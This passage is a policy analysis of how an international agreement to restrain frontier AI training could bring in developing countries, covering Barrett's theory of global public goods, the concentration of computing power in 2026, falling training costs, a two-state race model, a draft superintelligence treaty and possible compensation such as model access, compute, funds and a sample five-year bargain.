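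A country that takes in relocating firms needs much less technical ability of its own. Richard Seed only threatened to take cloning abroad, but in 2016 the American scientist John Zhang announced that he had gone abroad to complete a procedure that was not legal in the United States, the replacement of a mother's faulty mitochondria. The embryos were made in the United States and shipped to Mexico for transfer to the womb because Mexico had no rules against the procedure.

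Silicon Valley's AI companies are already exploring moving some of their computing offshore, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to host it, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Data centres there would still need chips that the United States can refuse to export. Governments can also apply a limit to their companies wherever those companies operate, which would make moving to the Gulf much less useful.

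The remaining danger is that a rich state will cite other countries' absence as its reason for not joining. In 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President George W. Bush cited the exemption of China and India when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The complaint was partly fair, since cuts by rich countries alone could not have stopped climate change. But the United States has since twice left the Paris Agreement, under which every country makes a contribution, so the exemption was probably not the whole reason.

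People who argue that the United States must keep racing to develop AI usually name China as the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." Hardly anyone makes this argument about Bangladesh. If China joined an agreement and Bangladesh did not, an American government could still use Bangladesh's refusal as a weak excuse to keep racing.

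### Barrett's theory of global public goods

A global public good benefits people in every country, whether or not their governments helped to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts these goods by whose efforts determine the outcome.

Some goods need only a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. Others depend on the weakest link. Polio, for example, can spread again from the last country that fails to eliminate it. Protecting the climate or the ozone layer takes an aggregate effort, so a small country's share barely matters. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of countries whose cooperation on climate change is not needed. Barrett also has categories for coordination, such as agreeing on standards for oil tankers, and for mutual restraint, in which countries refrain from doing something.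 His examples of restraint include nuclear non-proliferation and bans on biotechnology research.

The number of states needed for mutual restraint on AI, such as an agreement not to build superintelligence, depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If one system built anywhere could kill everyone, every state able to build it must refrain, and a single failure would defeat the agreement. A state that cannot build it will not do so whether or not it signs. Other harms from AI add up more gradually. If the concern is that automation will destroy jobs too quickly, a slowdown in the largest economies would achieve most of what a worldwide slowdown could, and a few states that refused to join would do limited damage.

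A state with little technology can also be important. Barrett's table, reproduced in an AI Impacts (2016) essay on superintelligence, lists the reflagging of ships as a weakest-link problem. A shipowner who dislikes one country's safety rules can register the vessel in another, and Panama and Liberia have two of the world's largest shipping registers without being great naval or industrial powers. A country that sold AI companies a similar way to avoid other countries' rules would matter for the same reason.

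The theory fits growth-linked technologies less well on cost-sharing. According to the table, mutual restraint does not require countries to share costs, presumably because refraining from something costs no money. That is roughly true of a nuclear test, but not of a technology that a government expects to cure or employ its people. Barrett's treatment of ozone, in which rich countries help poor ones, is therefore a better guide to bargaining over such technologies.

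Barrett treats bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, but Anomaly objects that the term applies only to outcomes that people everywhere can recognize as beneficial, whatever their moral views. A government is free riding if it agrees that a ban would help everyone but stays out to leave the restraint to others. If it instead thinks the research will save more lives than it endangers, it disagrees that the ban would help. Sanctions may get either government to join, but in the second case they would settle a dispute about risk by force.

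### Where AI capability was in 2026

By most measures, the United States and China have nearly all the capability that matters for frontier training. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the American research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. All other countries, rich or poor, share the remaining 18 percent. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

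Training is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. Cost helps explain why. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026, more than the yearly output of most countries.

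The supply of chips depends on different places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to Scher and colleagues, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of memory for those chips. China is building its own supply chain, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

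The states whose refusal could defeat a limit on frontier training this year are therefore the United States and China, which do the training, and perhaps a few suppliers. A supplier could defeat the limit by selling to a state outside the agreement. China is the only developing country among these states. Taiwan, one of the suppliers, is not a member of the United Nations and could not easily sign a treaty negotiated there. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

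### Developing countries that could become pivotal

The Gulf states have the clearest path. They have cheap energy, abundant capital and governments that can approve a power station quickly. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates, a joint project with the United States. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund manages more than $900 billion, so a $10 billion training run would cost it about 1 percent of its assets. Saudi Arabia lacks chips and experienced staff, however, and the United States still has considerable control over the chips. Epoch AI also warned in April that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

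Other countries are starting with less computing capacity, but India, Brazil and the Emirates are all building their own, according to Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe, including Japan, Australia, India and the Gulf states, will own around 11 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and 11 percent of a much larger total could be enough for a dangerous training run.

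An agreement that relied on tracking chips would depend more on honest customs enforcement in Malaysia than on Malaysian AI researchers, because chips may already be passing through the country to China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It separately estimates, with a very wide range, that smuggled chips from all routes make up about a third of China's computing capacity.

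Researchers could move more easily than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. India educated many of the engineers in American laboratories, and some might go home if American law stopped their research. A government that offered them money and freedom could assemble a capable team quickly, though the team would still need somewhere to train its models.

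Mineral suppliers' leverage is better suited to bargaining over an agreement's terms than to defeating it. The Democratic Republic of Congo could threaten to withhold cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, so the loss would affect electric cars long before data centres. Qatar might have a more useful threat, because before the war in Iran it supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. But withholding either material would slow AI, which is the purpose of the agreement. A mineral supplier could undermine restraint only by selling to a state outside the agreement.

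### What happens as the price falls

A list of pivotal states goes out of date because a given level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach. Suppose a training run able to produce a dangerous model costs $10 billion when governments sign an agreement, and the cost halves every year. After t years it is

$10 billion ÷ 2ᵗ,

which after five years comes to about $310 million. That is roughly the price of three or four modern fighter jets, and dozens of developing countries could afford it. After ten years it is under $10 million, which is within reach of a university or a criminal gang.

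Halving is only an assumption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, even without better chips. The table shows how many years pass before states with smaller budgets can afford the same run.

| Available budget (illustrative) | Cost falls to a third each year | Cost halves each year | Cost halves every four years |
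|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| $100 million | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| $10 million | 6.3 years | 10 years | 40 years |

The last column shows what an agreement might gain by restricting research into more efficient training as well as training itself. Scher and colleagues propose such restrictions for this reason, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, unmonitored. Such a cluster would need about two years to complete a training run of the size the draft prohibits. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after a little over four years the cluster could reach the same capability in about a week.

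Falling prices don't make every country a threat, because a state still needs chips, electricity, skilled people and some reason to take the risk, and suppliers can refuse to sell. The example also holds the dangerous level of capability fixed. If defences improved, a model that was dangerous at signing might be much less so five years later. But a treaty negotiated only among the states that can afford to build today's most advanced models would need some way to bring in the others before they could afford to build them too.

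Much biological research has been cheap from the start. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered from a company. Such a dangerous experiment needs trained people and a decent laboratory, which almost every country has or could have. Skill is still a barrier, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders, which limits the number of capable states. But negotiators of a ban on such research would immediately face something close to Barrett's weakest-link problem, because they could not begin with two governments and deal with the others later.

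### A model of two superpowers

Roussel and colleagues used game theory to challenge the view that pausing is always against a state's interests. Their model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a system built that way has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They assume that a system built by a state that chose to pause is safe.

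A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner's advantage costs the loser. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be worse than victory is good. When the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

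Here P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and σ represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

With evenly matched rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 for C, the severity of a catastrophe. Below that, both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. A similar formula gives a second threshold of about 8.9, above which a state should pause even if its rival races. They call this Safe Harmony. Between the two thresholds is Trust, where each state pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In a fourth world, Subversion, a frontrunner with a comfortable lead pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

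The lagging state's position is the most relevant to developing countries. With the same settings, a state with almost no chance of winning pauses only if C is above about 4.2, well over twice the threshold for an equal. It has little to lose by gambling, because the safe outcome is that its rival wins everything. But if the harm from losing were only a fifth of the value of winning (W = 0.2), the threshold would drop almost to zero. So in this model, how much a lagging country expects to suffer from another's victory matters more than how far behind it is.

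The result usefully corrects the claim that racing is always rational, but it has several limits. Racing is free in the model, while a real government far behind the frontier would have to spend billions on a very small chance of winning. The "pause" is closer to pacing than to a halt, because one of the two pausing states still ends up building superintelligence, though safely. C is also measured relative to the value of winning, and the earlier break-even calculation suggests that a poorer country may set C lower.

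Roussel and colleagues leave out smaller states, citing the concentration of computing power and talent, which is reasonable for 2026. They expect that adding players would narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational, because earlier work on AI races found that more competitors meant more danger. The falling price of training would gradually bring in those players, so a moratorium between the United States and China that was stable in its first year could become unstable even if neither government changed its mind.

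The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a moratorium more likely. Most of its evidence consists of statements by researchers, American opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes, mainly in rich countries. Little of it shows how a finance minister in Indonesia or Nigeria sees the risk. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

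### How the draft superintelligence agreement treats non-parties

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Council could also amend the agreement on its own, while other parties could only recommend changes.

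Members could keep using existing AI and could buy AI chips, which inspectors would monitor. For non-members, the draft sets a "presumption of denial" on sales of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also need authorization to sell them other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, although Scher and colleagues say members could end this access too.

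Under the draft, a party could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, against any state if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. These actions are a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft forbids using them to seize territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

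Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join willingly once they understand the danger, and access to chips to give them another reason. If they are right about the risk, the case for coercing any that refuse is strong. A country that builds something able to kill everyone endangers its neighbours, and sovereignty gives it no right to do that. International law already allows states to defend themselves.

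The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and extends it to pre-emptive action against a computer project. Many developing countries have long rejected even milder extensions of that article, and they remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. The difficulty is that a single party could judge the evidence and strike before the Council reviewed the decision. Because the Council needs consensus, it could never find against the United States or China without the accused government's vote.

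The threat of attack would also fall less evenly on countries in practice than it does on paper. A party could in principle bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but nobody would expect it to risk nuclear war. Brazil and Saudi Arabia have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government could share all the fears about superintelligence behind the treaty and still refuse to join on these terms, for reasons unrelated to growth.

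*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off India's supply of phone chips would hurt Indian consumers, the companies that assemble phones there and their customers abroad, so Indian officials might doubt that anyone would do it. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions exempted non-parties that obeyed its limits. A similar exemption would be possible if the arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest for Taiwan were extended to any country that accepted inspections. A government could then comply without recognizing the Council's authority, and the penalties would fall only on countries that refused the safety rules themselves.

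### Too early or too late

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025), an article in international relations, suggests that the timing of an agreement may matter as much as its membership. It holds that agreements tend to fail early in a technology's development because nobody knows what the technology will do and states differ widely in their ability to use it. These obstacles ease later, but by then companies, infrastructure and habits have grown up around the existing rules, so governments make the rules firmer without changing much of what they require. The article illustrates this with synthetic biology and nuclear power.

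Both examples fit reasonably well. Parties to the biodiversity convention have spent ten years discussing gene drives and synthetic biology without agreeing on strong limits. Governments adopted a binding nuclear safety convention in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, but it set mostly general duties and relied on countries to review one another's reports. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Switzerland proposed adding stricter design standards. The United States and others opposed the proposal, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

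Human cloning fits the early half of the theory less well. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a declaration on cloning that Langlois (2017) calls ambiguously worded and that received only ambivalent support. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they failed to agree on a binding ban because some, including Costa Rica and the United States, also wanted to forbid cloning for medical research. This disagreement was moral, and neither more knowledge nor more equal laboratory capacity would have resolved it. States have also succeeded in banning a technology early, as they did with blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had adopted them in any number, though they were giving up very little.

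Ozone is the clearest exception to the idea that a technology is hard to restrain once it is established. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs after industry had depended on them for decades, and affordable substitutes made that possible. The difficulty of overcoming lock-in therefore seems to depend on the alternatives, which is a less gloomy conclusion than the general tendency towards inefficiency that the article describes.

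AI has both problems. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and this kind of uncertainty makes cooperation hardest. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used game theory to identify conditions in which rational players would guarantee a disaster they all wanted to avoid. In his earlier experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually averted a simulated catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, and almost always failed when they did not. Meanwhile, more than a billion people already use AI, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres they will not want to leave idle.

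Lock-in is much weaker in most developing countries, which have few data centres and no frontier companies to protect. Kenya or Bangladesh would give up less by accepting a limit on frontier training now than after a decade of investment, and their signatures would become more valuable as the price of training fell. The leading states therefore have good reason to seek those signatures early. Kenya and Bangladesh also have reason to sign for only five years and then renegotiate, so that they keep the kind of leverage the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995 when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

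## What could be offered in exchange for restraint on AI

If the leading states want countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh to sign an agreement before those signatures are urgently needed, they will have to offer something in return. The obvious options are AI models, computing power and money, though a vote on the rules or an early end date for the agreement would cost less. But these offers would be poor compensation if the growth a country hopes for depends on the research the agreement would slow.

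### Can countries get the growth without the dangerous research?

In November 2026, the United Nations scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, was fairly hopeful about countries' options for gaining AI capacity. Frontier models are not the only route, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), because countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The panel said that open models, rented computing power and local data were enough to adapt a language model at modest cost. It thought data was the most reusable investment but attracted the least money.

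The panel's evidence includes applications for specific tasks in health and farming with documented benefits, according to a summary by the UN Innovation Network, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also cautioned that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around the safety protections more easily. Access also does little for a country that lacks expertise, relevant data and working institutions. The panel called the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models "uncertain", but they could still be large.

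The panel described what one country needs to build for itself. A worldwide halt to frontier AI development would also slow improvement in the cheaper models that such a country would use.

The case for keeping resources with the leading AI developers rests mainly on science and medicine. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that moving resources away from these developers could slow scientific progress. Even the countries receiving those resources could end up worse off if the delayed discoveries would have spread to them anyway. The study does not estimate this loss, and it notes that some people think slower development would be beneficial. The argument has become stronger since the study appeared, because frontier models can now do much more research on their own.

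A better tuberculosis vaccine would greatly help India or Nigeria, because the only licensed one dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. Finding one may not take a frontier model. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, changed much of biology with a tiny fraction of the computing power that companies now use to train frontier models, and an agreement could exempt specialized systems like it. A general model that could plan a whole research programme might still find things that specialized tools would miss. But doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, and it still kills more than a million people a year, largely because patients do not get diagnosed and treated in time.

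A country that accepted a pause could therefore probably keep most of the growth it expects from AI in the next few years, but it would give up some chance of an earlier medical breakthrough. Nobody can reliably estimate what that chance is worth. The leading states could at least promise that when frontier research produces a vaccine, every party to the agreement can buy it at cost.

### Access to models

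Ordinary access to AI would be a weak offer because most countries already have it. Dennis and colleagues found that people in most of the world could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by January 2025. Price was a more common obstacle, since a $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

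A guarantee of continued access would be worth more, especially since the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The firmest guarantee is a downloaded copy of the model, but it carries the safety risks of any open model. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse, or from more developers racing one another, could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

That danger depends on which models are already available. The British government's AI safety institute found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Refusing to give Ghana a model that is no more capable than one it can download would protect nobody. If a pause stopped the leading companies at some limit but let open developers catch up to it, countries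 that rely on open models might have something close to the best within a year. Negotiators would have to set the limit low enough for that to be safe.

Companies can keep control of more dangerous models by offering them only over the internet and monitoring their use. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests that the United States could offer monitored access to private frontier models in return for international agreements. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve badly. Pakistan would have more reason to trust such a body than a single American supplier, if no single government could order the body to cut off a customer.

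Safe access also requires local testing. If a model's protections are weaker in Hausa than in English, offering it to Nigerian clinics without further testing would spread the risk along with the benefit. Paying native speakers to build test sets, which the United Nations panel recommends, is a cheap remedy and helps a country judge what it is buying.

### Computing power

Computing power is more flexible than a finished product. A university in Dakar could use it to adapt a model to Wolof, and a health ministry could use it to read X-rays. At the 2025 price in the draft superintelligence agreement, a thousand high-end chips would cost about $31 million, not including electricity and staff. Without engineers and reliable electricity, most of that money would be wasted.

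Donors could provide cloud credits instead of hardware. Credits require no new buildings, and Dennis and colleagues point out that cloud companies could check that nobody was using them to train a dangerous model. But the supplier can withdraw them at any time. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that campaigners from developing countries want something more independent, a "global facility for public compute" that links research centres in a shared network. Governments have also begun to cooperate on training specialists. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that 14 countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Vietnam, have nominated institutions for a network to build AI capacity.

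Dennis and colleagues list slower progress at the frontier of AI among the drawbacks of giving chips away. That would be an advantage for an agreement meant to slow the frontier, though giving Senegal a few thousand chips would make no noticeable difference. Giving chips to a country that already has money and engineers is a greater worry. Some models of AI competition suggest that sharing technology with a state not far behind the leaders could lead it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Chips are therefore a safer gift to Senegal than to Saudi Arabia, though Saudi Arabia's refusal to join the agreement would do more damage.

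Donors' motives also affect what they choose to share. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between wanting to help poorer countries grow, to make them technologically independent, and to win allies or customers. A donor looking for customers would rather give credits for its own companies' services, perhaps on condition that the recipient uses no others. A recipient that wants independence should prefer chips and trained engineers, even if their nominal value is lower.

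### The proposed United Nations fund

The most developed funding proposal is a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity become able to run AI trials in schools, clinics and farming. It would pay for a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, and for a national strategy. Donors, United Nations bodies and recipients would have seats on its steering committee.

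António Guterres asked for the full $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying it was less than 1 percent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). It is unclear how much governments and companies had pledged or paid by early December. All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions.

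Other promises of help are even less firm. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, which takes note of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources, according to a South Centre policy brief. The Secretary-General had already complained in his report that several AI funds were announced without a clear source of money.

As proposed, the fund would not buy restraint. It would choose countries by need, whereas the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund paid members to give up particular chemicals. It would also concentrate on the countries furthest behind, whose refusal would damage an agreement least, and would give very little to India and the Gulf states.

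### Are the benefits owed anyway?

Attaching conditions to the fund might also be wrong. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It opens with obstetric forceps, which a family of London barber-surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties.

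They support the claim on several grounds, including human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and the fact that inventors draw on knowledge built up by people all over the world. The human rights argument is strongest where people need a technology to stay alive. They concede that AI does not yet meet that test in most of its ordinary uses, and they do not explain how to deliver the benefits.

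If they are right, withholding a medical model from Malawi because its government rejected a treaty would punish patients for a decision they did not make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar argument, that people everywhere should share in what AI produces because they bear some of its risk. But it notes that many international agreements work as a "deal". Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries receive what is roughly a payment for their genetic resources.

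The two views are compatible if the leading states provide a basic level of access to everyone and bargain only over any further access. They would lose some leverage, but mostly over countries that could not have undermined the agreement.

### A share of AI income

A share of AI income would grow if AI turned out to be more valuable than expected. Dennis and colleagues discuss one proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would have to make more than $1 trillion in profit in a year before it owed anything, so the promise would be of little use to a government facing an election in 2028.

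A levy on AI companies' revenue would raise money sooner. If that revenue were $500 billion a year, a 1 percent levy would raise $5 billion, less than a dollar for each person in the developing world. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund has some appeal as insurance, because its dividends would tend to rise as automation destroyed jobs in places like Bangladesh's garment factories.

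Companies have good reason to back out of promises to share profits once the sums become large. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the nonprofit kept a large stake. Profit shares could also undermine restraint, because a finance minister whose budget depended on AI dividends would have a new reason to oppose any limit that reduced them.

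### Votes, lighter duties and end dates

A vote in international AI governance would be easy to offer and new to many governments. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a United Nations advisory body, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while seven countries took part in all. Being included would matter little, however, if the real decisions were made elsewhere or a ministry had nobody to send.

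The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on an urgent safety decision. But on questions about money, access and renewal, they might accept a rule like that of the Multilateral Fund, where contested decisions need separate majorities of rich and poor members. That would protect developing countries from changes to the terms after they sign, which the draft superintelligence agreement would allow.

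Lighter duties would also be easy to offer, since a country with no large data centres has very little to inspect. It could file a short yearly statement and leave the testing of imported models to a shared body. The concession should reduce paperwork and expense but keep the limit on training, because otherwise a company could train a dangerous model there. Some trade restrictions would probably also have to apply to every country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and a single exempt country could become a route around it. According to Lean, campaigners who want common but differentiated responsibilities for AI also want a moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems such as spyware and social scoring.

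An end date reassures a government that the limits on AI are temporary, but AI may be just as dangerous when the date arrives. A condition for lifting the limits, such as proof that evaluators can reliably detect dangerous behaviour, is tied more closely to the danger, but it might never be met. The parties could combine the two by letting the agreement lapse after five years unless they vote to renew it. Chips and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime, so the parties should lift the limits gradually to avoid a sudden jump in capability.

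### The record on climate finance

Developing countries have heard promises like these before. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones deal with climate change. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted about $83 billion in 2020 and almost $116 billion in 2022, the first year the target was met. Most of the public money was loans. Oxfam, which counted only the value of the help to the recipients, put the 2022 figure at no more than $35 billion.

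At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, and India's delegate called the sum an "optical illusion". Promises of ordinary aid have fared worse. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

The climate money arrived late, and the two sides never agreed on what counted toward it. An AI agreement could easily lead to the same dispute. A company might count cloud credits at their list price of a million dollars when they cost far less to provide, and a donor might relabel an existing loan as part of its contribution. The agreement would have to specify how much must come as grants and how to value everything else.

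Paying in advance is the best protection against broken promises. For childhood vaccines, donor governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by them. The United Nations report says this nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years, and suggests similar bonds for AI. If a donor later defaulted, the recipient would already have spent the money, and bondholders would have to pursue the donor for repayment. However, such bonds require parliaments to commit money many years ahead, and a parliament's reluctance to do so would warn developing countries that the donor might not keep its promises.

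### Who receives the money

A payment to a government may never help the people who lose out from restraint. Donors could send cash directly to people's phones, which would avoid corrupt ministries and let poor families decide what they need. But money that bypasses the government might be better for the population and still do little to persuade the government to sign the treaty. Dennis and colleagues also expect objections to outsiders deciding how to distribute large sums inside a country.

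The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria offers a compromise. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Countries design their own programmes, but the fund ties payments to results and has an independent inspector general. The United Nations report recommends copying it, but "AI capacity" is much harder to measure than the number of patients a clinic treats. A ministry with targets to meet might issue thousands of training certificates to people who never use them. It would be better to pay for improvements in things people already care about, such as test scores or correct diagnoses.

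### Compensation without a ceiling

Donors could not calculate the cost of missed growth the way the ozone fund calculated the cost of converting factories, and because AI could affect almost every industry, a government could ask for almost any sum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their human-rights argument is "capped", because it loses force once people's basic needs are met. That would limit what the poor are owed on human-rights grounds, but not what a government with bargaining power could demand for signing an agreement.

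A time limit does more to keep the price down, because donors would pay only for a delay, not for the whole value of AI. The amount countries could claim would still be uncertain, but it would be bounded. Donors could pay for one year at a time, and both sides could revise the amount as they learned more.

### A sample bargain

A hypothetical country has 50 million people and a $120 billion economy, roughly the size of Kenya's. It uses AI but does not train frontier models. The United States and China have agreed to slow frontier training for five years and want the country to join.

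The country would promise to report large clusters of chips, to stop smugglers from re-exporting them, and not to host training above the agreed limit. It could still build data centres to run existing models, so it would keep most ordinary investment. Its main loss would be that better AI would arrive later.

The International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa implies that AI might add about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. If a quarter of that depended on new frontier models, a country with annual output of $120 billion would lose 0.1 points of growth in each year of restraint. Its output would be 0.1 percent lower in the first year and 0.5 percent lower in the fifth, for a five-year loss of 1.5 percent of one year's output, or $1.8 billion. If the country then caught up gradually over another five years, the total loss would be $3 billion.

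Suppose donors offer $60 million a year for five years, or $300 million in all. The table shows how much extra growth the country would need from using existing AI better to break even by the end of the five years. The calculation excludes inflation and other growth.

| Growth lost each year (illustrative) | Total loss over five years | Loss per person | Extra yearly growth needed to break even |
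|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 points | $1.8 billion | $36 | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 points | $9 billion | $180 | 0.48 points |
| 1 point | $18 billion | $360 | 0.98 points |

In the first row, the bargain looks reasonable. The $60 million a year could buy a thousand monitored chips in the first year, leaving $29 million for electricity and training, and in later years it could pay for teachers, data and testing in local languages. This spending could plausibly add 0.08 points of growth, though that is far from certain. In the last row, the same money is almost irrelevant, and a government that believed frontier AI would add a full point to growth should ask for a much shorter agreement or refuse.

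The country's negotiators should also ask for downloaded copies of several good models, and for the first year's money to be in an independent account before parliament ratifies. The country's duties should be suspended if later payments stop, except for the ban on hosting dangerous training, since lifting that would endanger its neighbours as well as the donors. It should have a vote on renewal after five years and a right to buy, at cost, any medicines that frontier research produces. In deciding whether to sign, it should count only help that it would not have received anyway.

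If a hundred countries received the same amount, donors would pay $6 billion a year. That is less than 1 percent of what the largest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026, but over five years it would be ten times the fund that Guterres requested. The bargain would be hardest to maintain if a company offered a country several billion dollars to host a forbidden training run. Donors could not afford to match such offers everywhere, so they would have to rely on controlling the supply of chips.
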